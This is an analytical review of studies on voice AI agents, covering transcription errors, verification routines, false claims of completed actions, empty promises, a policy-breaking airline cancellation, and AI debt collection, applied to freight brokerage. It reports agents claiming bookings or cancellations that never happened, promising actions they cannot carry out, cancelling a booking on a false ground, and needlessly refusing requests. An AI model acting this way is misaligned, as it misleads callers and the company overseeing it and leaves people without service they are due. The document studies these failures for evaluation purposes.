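A single trial of each task is also a poor guide to the next call. Ray and Barres ran the high-effort GPT agent three times on the regular calls with the routine. Its success rate barely changed (74.5%, 75.5% and 77%), but it got only 103 of the 200 tasks right every time. It got 86 right in some runs and wrong in others, and 11 wrong in all three. Most of its failures were therefore on values that it could record correctly on another attempt. If a broker phones its own agent, gives a pickup time and sees it saved correctly, that is weak evidence that the agent will record the same time correctly for the next dispatcher.

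### Noticing an error and repairing it

An agent that mishears a value can still store the right one if it checks the value and the check leads to a correction. The agents often either didn't check the value or checked it and still stored the wrong one.

The high-effort GPT agent's first version of a value was wrong 69% of the time, Gemini's 65% and Grok's 42%. GPT and Gemini verified about two thirds of these wrong values, by reading them back or asking for a spelling, but they also verified half of the values they had heard correctly, so they could only partly tell which values were doubtful. Grok had little need to tell them apart because it verified nearly every value.

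The agents usually failed to fix a wrong value even when they checked it with the caller. GPT corrected only 27% of the errors it verified, Gemini 37% and Grok 24%. The caller had corrected every wrong read-back, but the agents often repeated the mistake or invented a replacement. Grok was the worst of the three at fixing errors, so its lead came from hearing details more accurately the first time.

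The GPT agent lost more accuracy by failing to correct errors it had checked than by failing to check them. Of 100 values, it got 69 wrong at first, verified about 46 of those and corrected about 12. If it had verified all 69 and corrected them at the same rate, about 50 of the 100 values would have ended up correct. If it had corrected every error it verified, about 77 would have. An instruction to "double-check anything you are unsure of" mainly addresses the failure to check, which did less damage.

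Agents first recorded 347 values wrongly. They ended up with the correct value 35% of the time when they both asked for a spelling and read the value back, 26% with only a read-back, 24% with only a spelling and 10% with neither. The agents chose when to use each check, so the differences may partly reflect which values they found difficult. The gain from the prescribed routine is firmer evidence because the agents faced the same tasks with and without it. The four correction rates are all far below the 80% assumed for a read-back in the Dallas calculation. A read-back may still be worth its small cost, but the broker should not assume that a confirmed value is correct.

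Each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 percentage points lower with the caller voice it understood worst than with the one it understood best, yet no agent checked more often with its worst voice. Across the systems, success was higher with an elderly American voice than with voices that had Indian, Bangladeshi and Senegalese accents. The accents were synthetic, so the exact gaps may differ for real speakers. A broker can find out by measuring errors separately for the carriers it deals with.

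Ray and Barres also scripted six habits for callers and detected no effect on success from any of them. One habit was to give a wrong value and correct it at once, like the carrier in the freight experiment who changed 18,000 pesos to 18,500. They estimated an overall fall of 3.6 points when agents chose their own checks, with a margin of error from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of 3. They also note that some scripted habits may never have come up during the call.

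### Which values resemble the terms of a deal

Success depended heavily on the kind of value. The figures below combine three of the four configurations, with the agents choosing their own checks.

| Kind of value | Right in all three conditions | Closest equivalent in a freight deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 60% | Pickup day |
| Phone numbers | 47% | Driver's mobile number |
| Times | 43% | Loading time |
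| Personal names | 30% | Dispatcher's name |
| Codes | 25% | Load number or MC number |
| Names of properties | 18% | Name of a warehouse |
| Addresses | 10% | Where to load and unload |
| Email addresses | 8% | Where to send the confirmation |
| Invented names | 3% | Name of a small trucking company |
| Medicines | 2% | Unusual goods |

Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which helps an agent detect that something is missing. If it hears only nine digits of a US phone number, it can ask again. Missing parts are harder to detect in a street name, which can be almost any string of letters.

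Prices were not among the ten kinds of detail tested. They consist of digits, like phone numbers, but their format is much less help in spotting errors. $1,915 and $1,950 are both complete, plausible prices for the Dallas load, so in this respect a price is more like a surname. Loading times have the same problem, because eight o'clock and ten o'clock are both valid times.

Errors in email addresses also make errors in other details harder to catch. In the Dallas calculation, the dispatcher caught nine out of ten wrong loading times by reading the written confirmation. If the agent sends the confirmation to a misspelled address, nobody reads it, and the expected cost of a wrong loading time rises from $19.50 to the full $150. A broker that already has the carrier's email address on file should use it.

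The result for medicines looks easier to improve, because their names came from a standard list that the agents never saw. A broker can give its agent the open load numbers, the cities on the route and the names of known carriers, so the agent chooses among a few hundred possibilities instead of guessing at a spelling.

### Several details in one call

A freight deal needs more than one detail to be right. In calls with three fields, 75% of the values were correct, but all three were correct in only 53% of the calls.

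If errors in the three fields were independent, 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, of calls would be fully correct. The actual figure is higher, at 53%, because errors tended to occur in the same calls. In 100 calls, 75 of the 300 values were wrong, and these errors fell in 47 calls, or about 1.6 per failed call. A voice that is difficult for the agent could cause several errors in one call. For a booking with five fields at the same accuracy, independent errors would leave 24% of calls fully correct, and clustered errors would leave somewhat more.

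Ray and Barres then compared two ways of submitting several fields, both with the prescribed routine. In one, the agent submitted everything at the end. In the other, the system checked each field before the agent went on to the next, and the agent tried again if the value was wrong. Field-by-field checking raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. The experiment did not separate the effect of checking from that of retries, and Ray and Barres regard this part of their work as preliminary.

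The share of correct individual values rose less, from 78% to 86%. Failed calls halved, while wrong values fell by only about a third. One likely reason is that an agent stuck on one field never reached the ones after it. That failure is better for a broker because the agent can detect that it is stuck and escalate, whereas an agent that submits three values at the end hangs up without detecting an error.

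This kind of check needs a record to compare the value with. A broker can look up an MC number in the federal register to see whether the company's name matches, check a load number against its own loads, and check an address against postal data. But a price or loading time that the dispatcher has just stated isn't recorded anywhere else, so the broker cannot expect the increase from 64% to 82% for those details. For them, a lookup can only rule out values that make no sense, such as a loading time when the warehouse is closed.

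### Mishearing in longer calls

In a longer call, the agent also has to reason about what it heard. Two annotators classified the first serious error in 91 failed calls from *τ-Voice*, the earlier test of customer-service calls. Ray and colleagues, three of them then at Sierra and one at Princeton, report that the agent misheard something in 26 of these calls and made a reasoning error in 29. The simulated caller made the error in 14. In *τ-Elicitation*, the agent has little to do except record a value. Annotators reviewed 90 failures from that test and agreed on a cause for 66 of the agent's failures, of which 42 were transcription errors.

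Mishearing did more harm in *τ-Voice* than the 26 calls show. Agents had to find a customer's account before they could do anything else, and they often got the name or email address wrong even after the customer had spelled it, so they could not do what the customer wanted. In freight, an agent that cannot make out the MC number also cannot proceed, and the broker loses a possible deal. A misheard price does not interrupt the call, but it costs the broker money later.

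The annotators looked only at tasks that text models could do but most voice systems could not, or that most voice systems could do only with clean audio. These proportions therefore do not describe failed calls in general.

Ray and colleagues also added one difficulty at a time to the shopping calls. Accents lowered success by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered success by 18 points for xAI's model but only 1 for Google's, so a broker cannot assume that a test of one company's model applies to another's.

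Voice models have improved quickly since then. In an update on Sierra's website, Ray and colleagues report that the best score rose by 29 points in about two months, to 67% in April 2026, thanks to a Grok model that reasons before it acts. Reasoning evidently helps an agent finish a task, but it cannot recover a digit that the agent did not hear. The same model came first in *τ-Elicitation*, where its first version of a value was still wrong 42% of the time.

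### Callers who leave an error alone

The simulated callers in these tests want the agent to get the value right. The same is true in *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, which instructs its caller to repeat a misheard value more slowly and spell it with words such as "Charlie" for C. A dispatcher also wants the agent to get a loading time right, but does not want it to correct a price that is $35 too high.

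Read-backs can then make the remaining errors one-sided. Suppose the agent mishears 100 prices, half of them $35 too high and half $35 too low. Without read-backs, the errors cancel out and the broker pays the right amount on average. With read-backs, carriers object only to the low prices. If the agent corrects 35% of those, about 32 low prices and all 50 high ones remain, and the broker overpays by about $6 per misheard price. Real carriers would push harder to get low prices corrected, which would increase the overpayment. The read-backs would still prevent some disputes with underpaid carriers, but they would not protect the broker's margin.

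People may also let errors stand when they gain nothing from them, because they are in a hurry or did not listen closely. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for habits like these that cause text agents to fail. Most of the researchers are at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and two work for Cresta, which sells AI for call centres.

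They had a language model read an agent's conversations, rewrite the simulated user's manner to make the task harder, and keep the versions that caused more failures. The user had to pursue the original goal and answer direct questions truthfully, and could not invent facts. GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 points. In telephone-company support, for example, it fell from 82% to 56%.

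One habit Xie and colleagues identified is "uncorrected assumptions", in which the user lets a wrong inference or incomplete work stand. They compared 139 pairs of conversations, each with one success and one failure at the same task. When users left assumptions uncorrected or gave little information, agents often accepted the user's report without checking it with an available tool. This is only an association, and because the simulated users had several difficult habits at once, the fall from 82% to 56% does not measure the effect of uncorrected assumptions alone.

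An agent can also miss a detail it asked about if the user answers only part of the question and the agent guesses the rest. In one programming task, the agent asked which temperature units to use and where to draw the line between "cold" and "hot". The user answered only the question about units, so the agent made up its own temperature limits, and its program failed. With an ordinary simulated user in the same task, the agent got the limits, noticed that the list was incomplete and asked for the rest. On the phone, an agent might ask, "When can your driver load, and is it a 53-foot trailer?" and hear only "After ten." It should then ask about the trailer again. A check that blocks bookings with an empty trailer field would not help if the model had filled the field with a guess.

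Agents also can't rely on a vague closing question to catch mistakes. In a shopping task, the simulated customer took "Is there anything else?" to refer only to the item under discussion, but listed every remaining request when the agent asked about specific kinds of change. The Dallas agent would have been more likely to catch a mistake by asking "So your driver will be there at eight?" than "Is everything correct?"

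Xie and colleagues were looking for difficult users, not typical ones, so it is unknown how often real callers behave like this. The result also depended heavily on which model played the user. When they gave the same instructions to two other models, the 25-point fall in telephone support shrank to 4 or 5 points. On an index that compares simulated users with people, the difficult users in the airline tasks scored 73, the standard ones 68 and actual people 91. The failures still appear to be genuine. Human reviewers examined 150 of them and found that the user had behaved legitimately in 148 and that the agent had made an identifiable mistake in 143.

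The voice tests also can't show whether a listener would mishear a read-back, because the simulated callers read the agent's words as text. Ray and Barres had an AI model listen to the agents' speech, and it found clear defects, such as mispronounced or missing words, in 2–4% of utterances. None of these affected the scores. On a real call, the agent might say "nineteen fifty" and the dispatcher might hear "nineteen fifteen", the price she had asked for, and honestly agree. Ray and Barres warn that simulated calls in English do not show that an agent is ready for use.

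When an agent confirms a price, asking the caller for the digits has an advantage over reading the price back, because the agent does not reveal what it heard. If the Dallas agent had asked, "Could you give me that rate one digit at a time?" before naming a figure, the dispatcher could still have raised her price in her answer, but she would not have known that the agent was about to offer her $1,950. "One, nine, one, five" is also harder to confuse with 1950 than "nineteen fifteen" is.

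## Two tests of false claims and promises by agents

An agent that hears every digit correctly can still mislead the dispatcher, for instance by telling her the load is hers without saving the booking. VAmoS Bench (Meyer and colleagues), which used systems available in late July 2026, compared what voice agents said on simulated calls to a bank with what they did in the bank's systems. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested in writing whether AI agents promise to do things they have no means of doing. Neither test involves negotiation, but an agent that agrees terms by phone can make the same kinds of false claims and promises.

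### 3,300 calls to a fictional bank

Each agent in VAmoS Bench played "Riley", who handles payment cards for a fictional bank. Riley can look up a customer, find a card, change its status, order a replacement and update a delivery. Before revealing or changing anything, Riley must get the card's last four digits, the caller's name, and the address or phone number on file.

The test has 100 scenarios. In each, a synthetic caller pursues a private goal, such as getting a lost card replaced, and the agent works with a fresh database containing the caller's records. Meyer and colleagues set one to three pass-or-fail criteria for each scenario in advance. A language model then graded every call by reading the conversation, the agent's tool calls and the data they returned. Eleven agents each completed every scenario three times, for a total of 3,300 calls.

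The agents met all the criteria in 63.1% of calls. The best agent did so in 71% and the worst in 43%. Only 55 calls failed to connect, so most failures happened during the conversation. Agents passed 65.8% of the simple calls, which typically needed at most one change to a card. They passed 52.2% of the complex calls, which needed several dependent actions or involved more than one card. Every agent did worst on the complex calls. Booking a load is more like a complex call, because the agent has to check the price, look up the warehouse's hours, save the booking and report it correctly.

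The choice of models seems to matter more than the software that connects them. Three agents with almost the same models but different software each passed 69–71% of calls. When Meyer and colleagues kept one agent's software but replaced all its models with NVIDIA's, its score fell from 71% to 43%, partly because the new speech service failed to start on 33 of 300 calls. Six of the eleven agents used GPT-4.1 mini, the same small language model that the cascades used in the freight experiment, so agents with stronger models may do better.

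All the researchers work for Veris AI, which built and runs the platform used for the simulated calls. The company stands to gain if buyers decide they need such simulations.

### Comparing what an agent said with what it did

Meyer and colleagues reviewed the grader's explanations for the 1,290 criteria the agents failed and found at least 27 explicit mismatches between what an agent said and what the records showed. Ten of the eleven agents had at least one mismatch. In 14 cases, no tool call supported the agent's claim. In four, the agent contradicted what a tool had returned. In the other nine, it spoke too early or misstated the existing situation.

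One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. A freight agent could make the same kind of false claim when a dispatcher moves her pickup from Thursday to Friday. If it says it has cancelled the Thursday booking but has only made the Friday one, the broker will still expect a truck on Thursday.

A reviewer has to compare the transcript of that call with the database to see that the cancellation never happened. The transcript alone would look fine, because the agent said exactly what the dispatcher wanted to hear, and so would the database, since a carrier may well have bookings on two consecutive days.

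Some errors leave no trace in the database. If Riley reads out an address before checking who is calling, the database ends up the same as after a correct call. Ray and colleagues scored the calls in *τ-Voice* by the final state of the database, so their scoring could not detect this error.

An agent also takes a risk if it says "You're booked" before it calls the booking tool. If the booking succeeds, the transcript and the database agree, and nobody notices the risk. If another carrier has just taken the load, the agent has promised it to a second carrier. Xu and colleagues distinguish between producing a tool call, sending it and establishing what happened afterwards. The agent should say "You're booked" only after it has established that the booking exists.

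A booking can also exist without an agreement. When Popoca Moran and colleagues had their recorded carrier talk over the agents, the agents registered 35 agreements, 13 of which the carrier had not accepted. A company therefore has to look for both deals that appear only in its records and actions that appear only in the conversation.

The 27 mismatches amount to about one in 120 graded calls, but the real number is probably higher. The review covered only failed criteria, and 81 of the 100 scenarios had a single criterion, so a false statement about anything else could go uncounted. The grader may also have missed some. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that language models were poor at telling a text agent's false claims of success from real successes, because they took its confident closing words as evidence. Meyer and colleagues gave their grader narrower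 questions but did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

Advani's own count is much higher. In 45–48% of failed airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming it had done what the customer wanted. Advani identified these cases mainly from the wording of the closing message, so they may include agents that did what they said but made another mistake in the same task. In phone-company support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks could explain the lower rate. If checking does help, a broker could text the booking to the dispatcher while she is still on the line and have the agent ask her to open it.

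### Callers who want to skip a step

The bank's procedure requires Riley to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Agents passed 13 of 33 calls in which an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, and one of 33 in which the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze. The procedure required the offer even after the caller had refused a freeze, though making it then may seem pointless.

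A dispatcher can apply the same pressure by saying, "Just book it, I've got another broker waiting." The agent is then likely to skip the read-back. A fixed checking routine helped in *τ-Elicitation*, but the callers in that test were patient. With a hurried carrier, the agent may drop the routine if it exists only in the instructions. Code can block a booking until the transcript contains a read-back of the price and a reply, but it cannot easily detect whether "yeah, yeah" was an answer to the price.

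The agents were better at resisting tricks, passing all 33 calls in which the caller tried to bypass verification by invoking a branch manager. But when a caller failed verification and asked which detail was wrong, the agents passed only 13 of 33 calls. An agent that reveals which detail was wrong helps a fraudster guess again, even if it refuses to access or change the account.

In a negotiation with a carrier, the broker's secret is the maximum price it will pay. An agent that refuses $2,300 but adds "that's three hundred over what I can do" has told the carrier that the broker will pay $2,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues prevented this by not giving the language model the maximum. Even so, a carrier can find the limit by starting high and coming down in small steps until the agent accepts.

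### Promises that nothing will carry out

Suppose the dispatcher wants $2,300 and the agent ends the call with "My manager will call you today." She keeps her truck free and waits. If the agent has no way to notify anyone, the manager won't know to call.

Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. The agent promises to do something after the current turn, or says that someone else will, and nothing in its tools or software can make that happen. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing the conversation back. Anyone who knows what the agent can do can identify an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas nobody can identify an ordinary broken promise until the time for keeping it has passed.

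They distinguish empty promises from unanchored ones, which the agent could make good with a tool call but doesn't. They also count false claims of completed actions, in which the agent reports something as done although no tool call did it. Applied to a negotiation, the distinctions look like this:

| The agent says | What happens in the system | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My manager will call you today." | The agent has no way to alert the manager | Empty promise |
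| "My manager will call you today." | The agent could create a task for the manager but does not | Unanchored promise |
| "My manager will call you today." | The agent creates the task | No failure, although the manager may still forget |
| "I have booked you at $2,400." | The agent has not saved a booking | False claim |
| "I have booked you at $2,400." | The agent saves the booking at $2,400 | No failure, even if the maximum is $2,000 |

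An agent's promise can be empty for several reasons. The agent may lack the tool to keep it, as when it says "I'll email you the directions" but cannot send email. It may not be running at the promised time, as when it says "I'll call you at four" but its software starts only when a carrier phones in. Or the promise may depend on someone the agent cannot commit, such as the manager.

An empty promise is a wrong commitment even if the broker would have kept it, because nobody at the brokerage knows about it. A false claim can also hide a missed detail. If the agent says "I've put ten o'clock in the booking" but the booking still has 8 a.m., the dispatcher has less reason to read the written confirmation. If she then catches only half of such errors instead of nine out of ten, the expected cost rises from $19.50 to $77.50.

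### How often the models made them

Tang and colleagues collected 293 English requests for something to happen later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and "Have someone contact me about this charge." They gave these to four small models that anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B.

Each model answered with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock and a document search, and with the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for reaching human staff. It played either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company. In half of the runs, its instructions explained what it could and could not do after its reply. The four models produced 23,440 replies in total.

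As general assistants with no tools and no such explanation, the four small models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The best of them failed in 35.5% and the worst in 59.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. It usually replied that it could not do what the user wanted, and it made no false claim in any of its 5,860 replies. But GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own, and it ran with different settings from the small models.

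Tang and colleagues chose requests that invite a promise, so the rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. They wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. Across both roles, the small models without tools failed on 52% of the template requests, 26% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12% of those from a customer-support collection. But carriers and brokers often ask each other to call back, send a document or hold a load, so a freight agent would have many occasions to make an empty promise.

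Without tools, the models failed in 30.6% of replies in the support role, less often than as general assistants. But 27% of their promises in the support role were that a colleague or team would do something, compared with 1% in the general role. An agent that negotiates for a company also speaks on its behalf, so it is likely to say things like "my manager will call you." The ticket system made it possible to keep such promises, but when a promise needed a tool call, the models in the support role still left it out 12.5% of the time. This figure includes replies in which they were still asking the customer for information.

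Each tool helped only with the promises that assistants could use it to keep. General assistants failed in 14.8% of replies with a scheduler, 23.7% with a ticket tool and 28.8% with a memory tool. With the memory tool, they falsely told the user in about a tenth of replies that they had saved something. An agent on a freight call would do the same if it said "I've noted that your driver can't load before ten" without saving a note.

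Two people checked the automated grading on a sample of 300 replies. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but they judged that 31% of the replies it marked as failures were not failures. In most of these false alarms, the model had declined or asked a question. Even if Tang and colleagues resolve every such disagreement in the models' favour, the small models' failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

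### Three remedies and the refusals they caused

The simplest remedy was to add a few facts to the model's instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A stronger version told the model to call the right tool now, never promise a later action without a tool call, and say plainly if no tool can help. The third remedy was to check each finished reply and, if the check found a failure, have the same model rewrite the reply before the user saw it.

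A model can avoid every empty promise by refusing everything, so Tang and colleagues also counted needless refusals, such as "I can't set reminders" from a model that has a scheduler. These are the results for the small models as general assistants:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
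| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Instructions on what to do | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Without tools, the models could not carry out any of the requests, so every refusal was justified. The facts about their limits helped these models but did not help a model with a scheduler, because knowing its limits did not make it use the scheduler.

When the model had a scheduler, the detailed instructions prevented 4.4 failures per 100 requests but added about 5.8 needless refusals. The refusal rate rose by 8.8 percentage points among requests that the scheduler could serve, which were about two thirds of the total. The instructions are therefore worthwhile only if a false promise does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For a broker, the refusal may do more harm, because a dispatcher who hears "I can't arrange a call back" may give her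 truck to someone else at once, although the agent could have arranged the call.

Rewriting prevented 12.5 failures per 100 requests and added only about 0.5 needless refusals. With the memory tool, however, refusals rose by 5 percentage points among requests that the model could have served. The result also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the same automated check selected the replies to rewrite and then graded them. Any failure that the check missed stayed in the reply and was counted as a success.

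Rewriting also left the model's tool calls unchanged. It could turn "I'll remind you at nine" into an admission that there was no reminder, but it could not set one. A dispatcher would know not to wait for a manager's call, but she still would not get one. A broker could instead send the flagged promise back to the agent with an instruction to create the task, though Tang and colleagues did not test this.

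### Checking a promise before the agent speaks

Checking what an agent says during a phone call lengthens the pauses. Advani found that a language model took about four seconds to judge a finished conversation. The carrier in the freight experiment already waited two or three seconds for a typical answer, so adding four more on every turn would be hard to accept. A simple statistical classifier that looks for typical word patterns took about a millisecond, but half of its flags were false alarms when Advani set it to flag a tenth of the conversations.

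In a cascade, ordinary code can look for phrases such as "booked" or "will call you" and hold back only the sentences that contain them until it finds a matching tool call, so the agent doesn't need a slow check on every sentence. Such a filter can miss promises that are worded differently. When Tang and colleagues searched old chat logs for empty promises, they first selected replies that contained wording like "I'll" or "saved". They estimated that their word list missed about one in seven of the replies with an empty promise.

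The broker can also have the booking tool, instead of the language model, word the confirmation. Once the tool has saved the load, it could return the sentence "You're booked at nineteen fifteen, loading at ten on Thursday" for the agent to read out. If the save fails, the tool returns no sentence. The tool for non-monetary concessions in the freight experiment worked similarly.

This works only if the agent uses the tool. All three systems offered concessions about equally often, but GPT-Live used the concession tool 31 times, while the two cascades used it 122 and 123 times. In 61 of its 77 calls, GPT-Live offered at least one concession that the tool had not recorded. The cascades did so in 16 and 20 calls. Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, but they are large and come from actual negotiations over freight rates.

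One concession an agent offered a carrier was priority for the next available route in the area. If the system has no record of the offer, the carrier may call the next week to claim it and reach an employee who has never heard of it.

When GPT-Live spoke before a price or concession result arrived, it was typically about two thirds of a second early, which is enough time to say "You're booked." *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a speech model that may say work is starting but must not claim success before the task is complete. An evaluator penalises premature promises. The model could say "I'm saving that now", for example, which remains true if the booking then fails. Training of this kind makes a false "You're booked" less likely but does not rule it out, so a broker that lets the model talk during tool calls still needs to check what the model said against the result.

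### An unauthorised price that the system records

Suppose the broker's maximum is $2,000, but the agent says "I have booked you at $2,400" and saves the booking at that price. The statement is true, the tool call exists and the database matches the conversation. Under the rules that Tang and colleagues used, the reply would count as a success. It would still count if the agent had saved $2,040 by mistake, because they checked only that the agent called a suitable tool, not what values it entered. VAmoS Bench contains no negotiated prices, so it does not test this case.

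*The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a similar case from a text-based airline test. An agent told a customer that a booking qualified for a full refund because the customer had made it within the last 24 hours. The booking was older than that, and the airline's policy did not allow the cancellation on any other ground. The agent cancelled it anyway and repeated the false reason afterwards. Comparing the agent's messages with the system's record would show no problem with the cancellation, since it appeared in both. A reviewer would have to check the booking date against the airline's policy.

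Meyer and colleagues' method could cover such cases, because their criteria can include any rule the company has written down. "The agent never agrees to more than $2,000" would be easy to add, and a hard limit in the booking tool could also reject a price of $2,400. Other promises are harder to test. If the agent offers a carrier first choice of next month's loads and records the offer accurately, the grader can mark it as wrong only if the broker has listed the concessions its agent may make.

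## Debt collection: AI callers compared with human callers

Unlike a freight agent, which has to avoid promising too much, a debt-collection agent mostly tries to get the borrower to promise to pay by a certain time. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared AI and human callers using the records of a Chinese online lender. The human callers collected clearly more. But the cases date from 2021 and 2022, and the software was much simpler than a current voice agent.

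### The lender's AI caller

The lender's customers are mostly under 30 and usually pay 24% interest a year. The lender starts phoning on the second day after a missed payment. Its AI caller, in use since 2018, had a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. The AI caller confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. Then it sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay, a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answered from a script.

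The AI had very little to bargain with. It could extend the deadline from two hours to the end of the day, but no further. If a borrower said he was in hospital, one of its scripted answers was to say sorry and ask whether he could repay now. Human callers had templates too, but they could depart from them, and part of their pay depended on how much they collected.

### Two comparisons with human callers

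Borrowers with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay dealt almost entirely with the AI. Above that amount, human callers took over by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is probably much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff should reflect who made the calls. Choi and colleagues used 1,010,540 cases with 100 to 500 yuan outstanding, excluding first missed payments, which always went to human callers. They found no significant difference at the cutoff in overdue amount, credit score, age, gender or education.

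The lender also ran a randomised experiment with 147,424 larger loans whose borrowers had fallen behind for the second time. The AI called a random half of them on days 2 to 5, and people took over on day 6. People called the other half from the start.

The table shows the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected, including late fees and discounted slightly for later payment.

| Day after the due date | Small loans just below the cutoff (AI) | Small loans just above it (people from day 6) | Experiment: AI first, then people | Experiment: people throughout |
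| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

For small loans, the gap between human and AI callers reached 9 percentage points after a month and was still almost 5 points after a year. It narrowed because human callers collected little after the first month, while the AI kept calling each remaining borrower almost twice a day.

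The earliest figures for small loans are hard to explain. On days 2 and 3, the AI also handled about 80% of the cases just above the cutoff, so only about one in five of those borrowers had a human caller. To produce a gap of 3.8 points, the human callers would have had to raise repayment by 19 points, more than twice the effect in the randomised experiment. The later figures are easier to interpret because people handled every case above the cutoff from day 6.

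### After people take over

In the experiment, the borrowers whom the AI called first had repaid 12 percentage points less than the other group by day 5. Once people took over, the gap shrank to about 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, then hardly changed. A year later, the AI group had still repaid 0.7 points less, or about 1% of what the other group had repaid.

This comes to about 10 yuan ($1.50) on the average overdue amount of 1,523 yuan. The lender's savings on callers' salaries reduced the loss to about 6 yuan. That figure excludes the cost of recruiting and managing callers, the cost of developing the software, and later instalments.

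Borrowers in the AI group were more likely to miss each of the next 12 monthly payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the first (62.7% against 60.4%) and 1.3 points for the twelfth. Choi and colleagues interpret this as wider alienation from the lender. But the lender kept borrowers in their groups, so the AI usually made the first calls again when someone caught up and then fell behind. The missed payments may therefore reflect repeated AI calls, or borrowers having learned that being late brings only a call from a machine. The shortfall on the original payment is better evidence of a lasting effect from the first calls, because human callers generally kept a case once they had taken it over.

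To test whether any weak start would have done the same damage, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers who first got a less effective human caller. Those first called at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those who started with an inexperienced caller repaid 1.1 points less. Both gaps disappeared within days. This suggests that AI calls are particularly damaging, but the researchers note that even these human callers did much better than the AI.

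The weekend comparison is also inconclusive. The AI's early shortfall of 12 points led to a permanent loss of 0.7 points, about 6% of the shortfall. If the same fraction of the shortfall from a weekend start became permanent, the loss would be 0.1 points, which is too small for the study to have detected.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lender should assign its most reliable borrowers, who may only need a reminder, to AI callers. Among the small loans, the gap between AI and human callers after a year was smallest for borrowers with high credit scores, which supports doing so. In the experiment, however, those borrowers showed the largest lasting loss from a first call by AI.

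### Do promises to an AI bind less?

Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine. Their evidence comes from the first call each borrower answered on day 2. After talking to the AI, 44% promised to pay, compared with 65% after talking to a person. Of those who promised, 34% in the AI group and 54% in the human group paid the same day. Among borrowers who promised nothing, the difference was much smaller, with 22% and 28% paying that day.

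The AI counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. This difference should have lowered the share of promises to people that were kept by the evening, so it cannot explain why borrowers kept a smaller share of their promises to the AI. The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 100 calls in which the AI had recorded a promise and found one in 84. If the other 16 borrowers paid as rarely as those who promised nothing, borrowers still kept only about 37% of their real promises to the AI on the same day.

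A more serious objection is that human callers followed up on promises to pay sooner. When they called back the same day, they waited about an hour and a half on average, while the AI waited more than three and a half hours. An hour after the first call, borrowers who had promised a person were only 3 percentage points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the AI. The gap grew to 20 points by the end of the day, so most of it developed when follow-up calls could have affected payment.

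Choi and colleagues estimate that slower follow-up explains at most 1.4 points of the 8.8-point first-day gap in money collected. But they extrapolated from differences among human callers, and the AI took far longer to call back than even the slowest third of those callers, who averaged 107 minutes.

Other differences also explain part of the gap. Human callers phoned more often, and the shorter time between their calls accounts for about 1.7 points. They also phoned borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often. From April 2022, the lender stopped all calls to relatives and colleagues before day 5, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less than human callers through day 4.

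Human calls also lasted longer, 47 seconds against 28, although borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either caller within ten seconds. A borrower who stays on the line but gets a poor answer to his question may pay less for that reason, regardless of how obligated he feels to a machine. The experiment reliably shows that this AI collected less, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from a weaker sense of obligation, worse conversations or slower follow-up.

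### What newer voice agents might change

The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study, mainly to improve speech recognition and understanding. Between the first and fourth versions, the amount collected by day 5 rose by 3 points. Human callers then collected about 2 points less on day 6, presumably because the easier borrowers had already paid. Choi and colleagues found no sign that the fourth version did less lasting damage than the first.

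All these versions sorted replies into fixed categories, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can discuss a borrower's circumstances and arrange instalments. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents such negotiation as the advance over earlier systems, some of which could only track information and send reminders. No published field experiment seems to have repeated the lender's comparison using voice agents from 2025 or 2026.

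The vendor Parloa claims the opposite result. In its *Debt collection* (2026), AI agents get payment commitments from 66% of customers and human agents from 51%. The AI agents' lead is smaller for payments made during the conversation, 62% to 57%. Neither comparison means much unless the AI and human agents spoke to similar customers.

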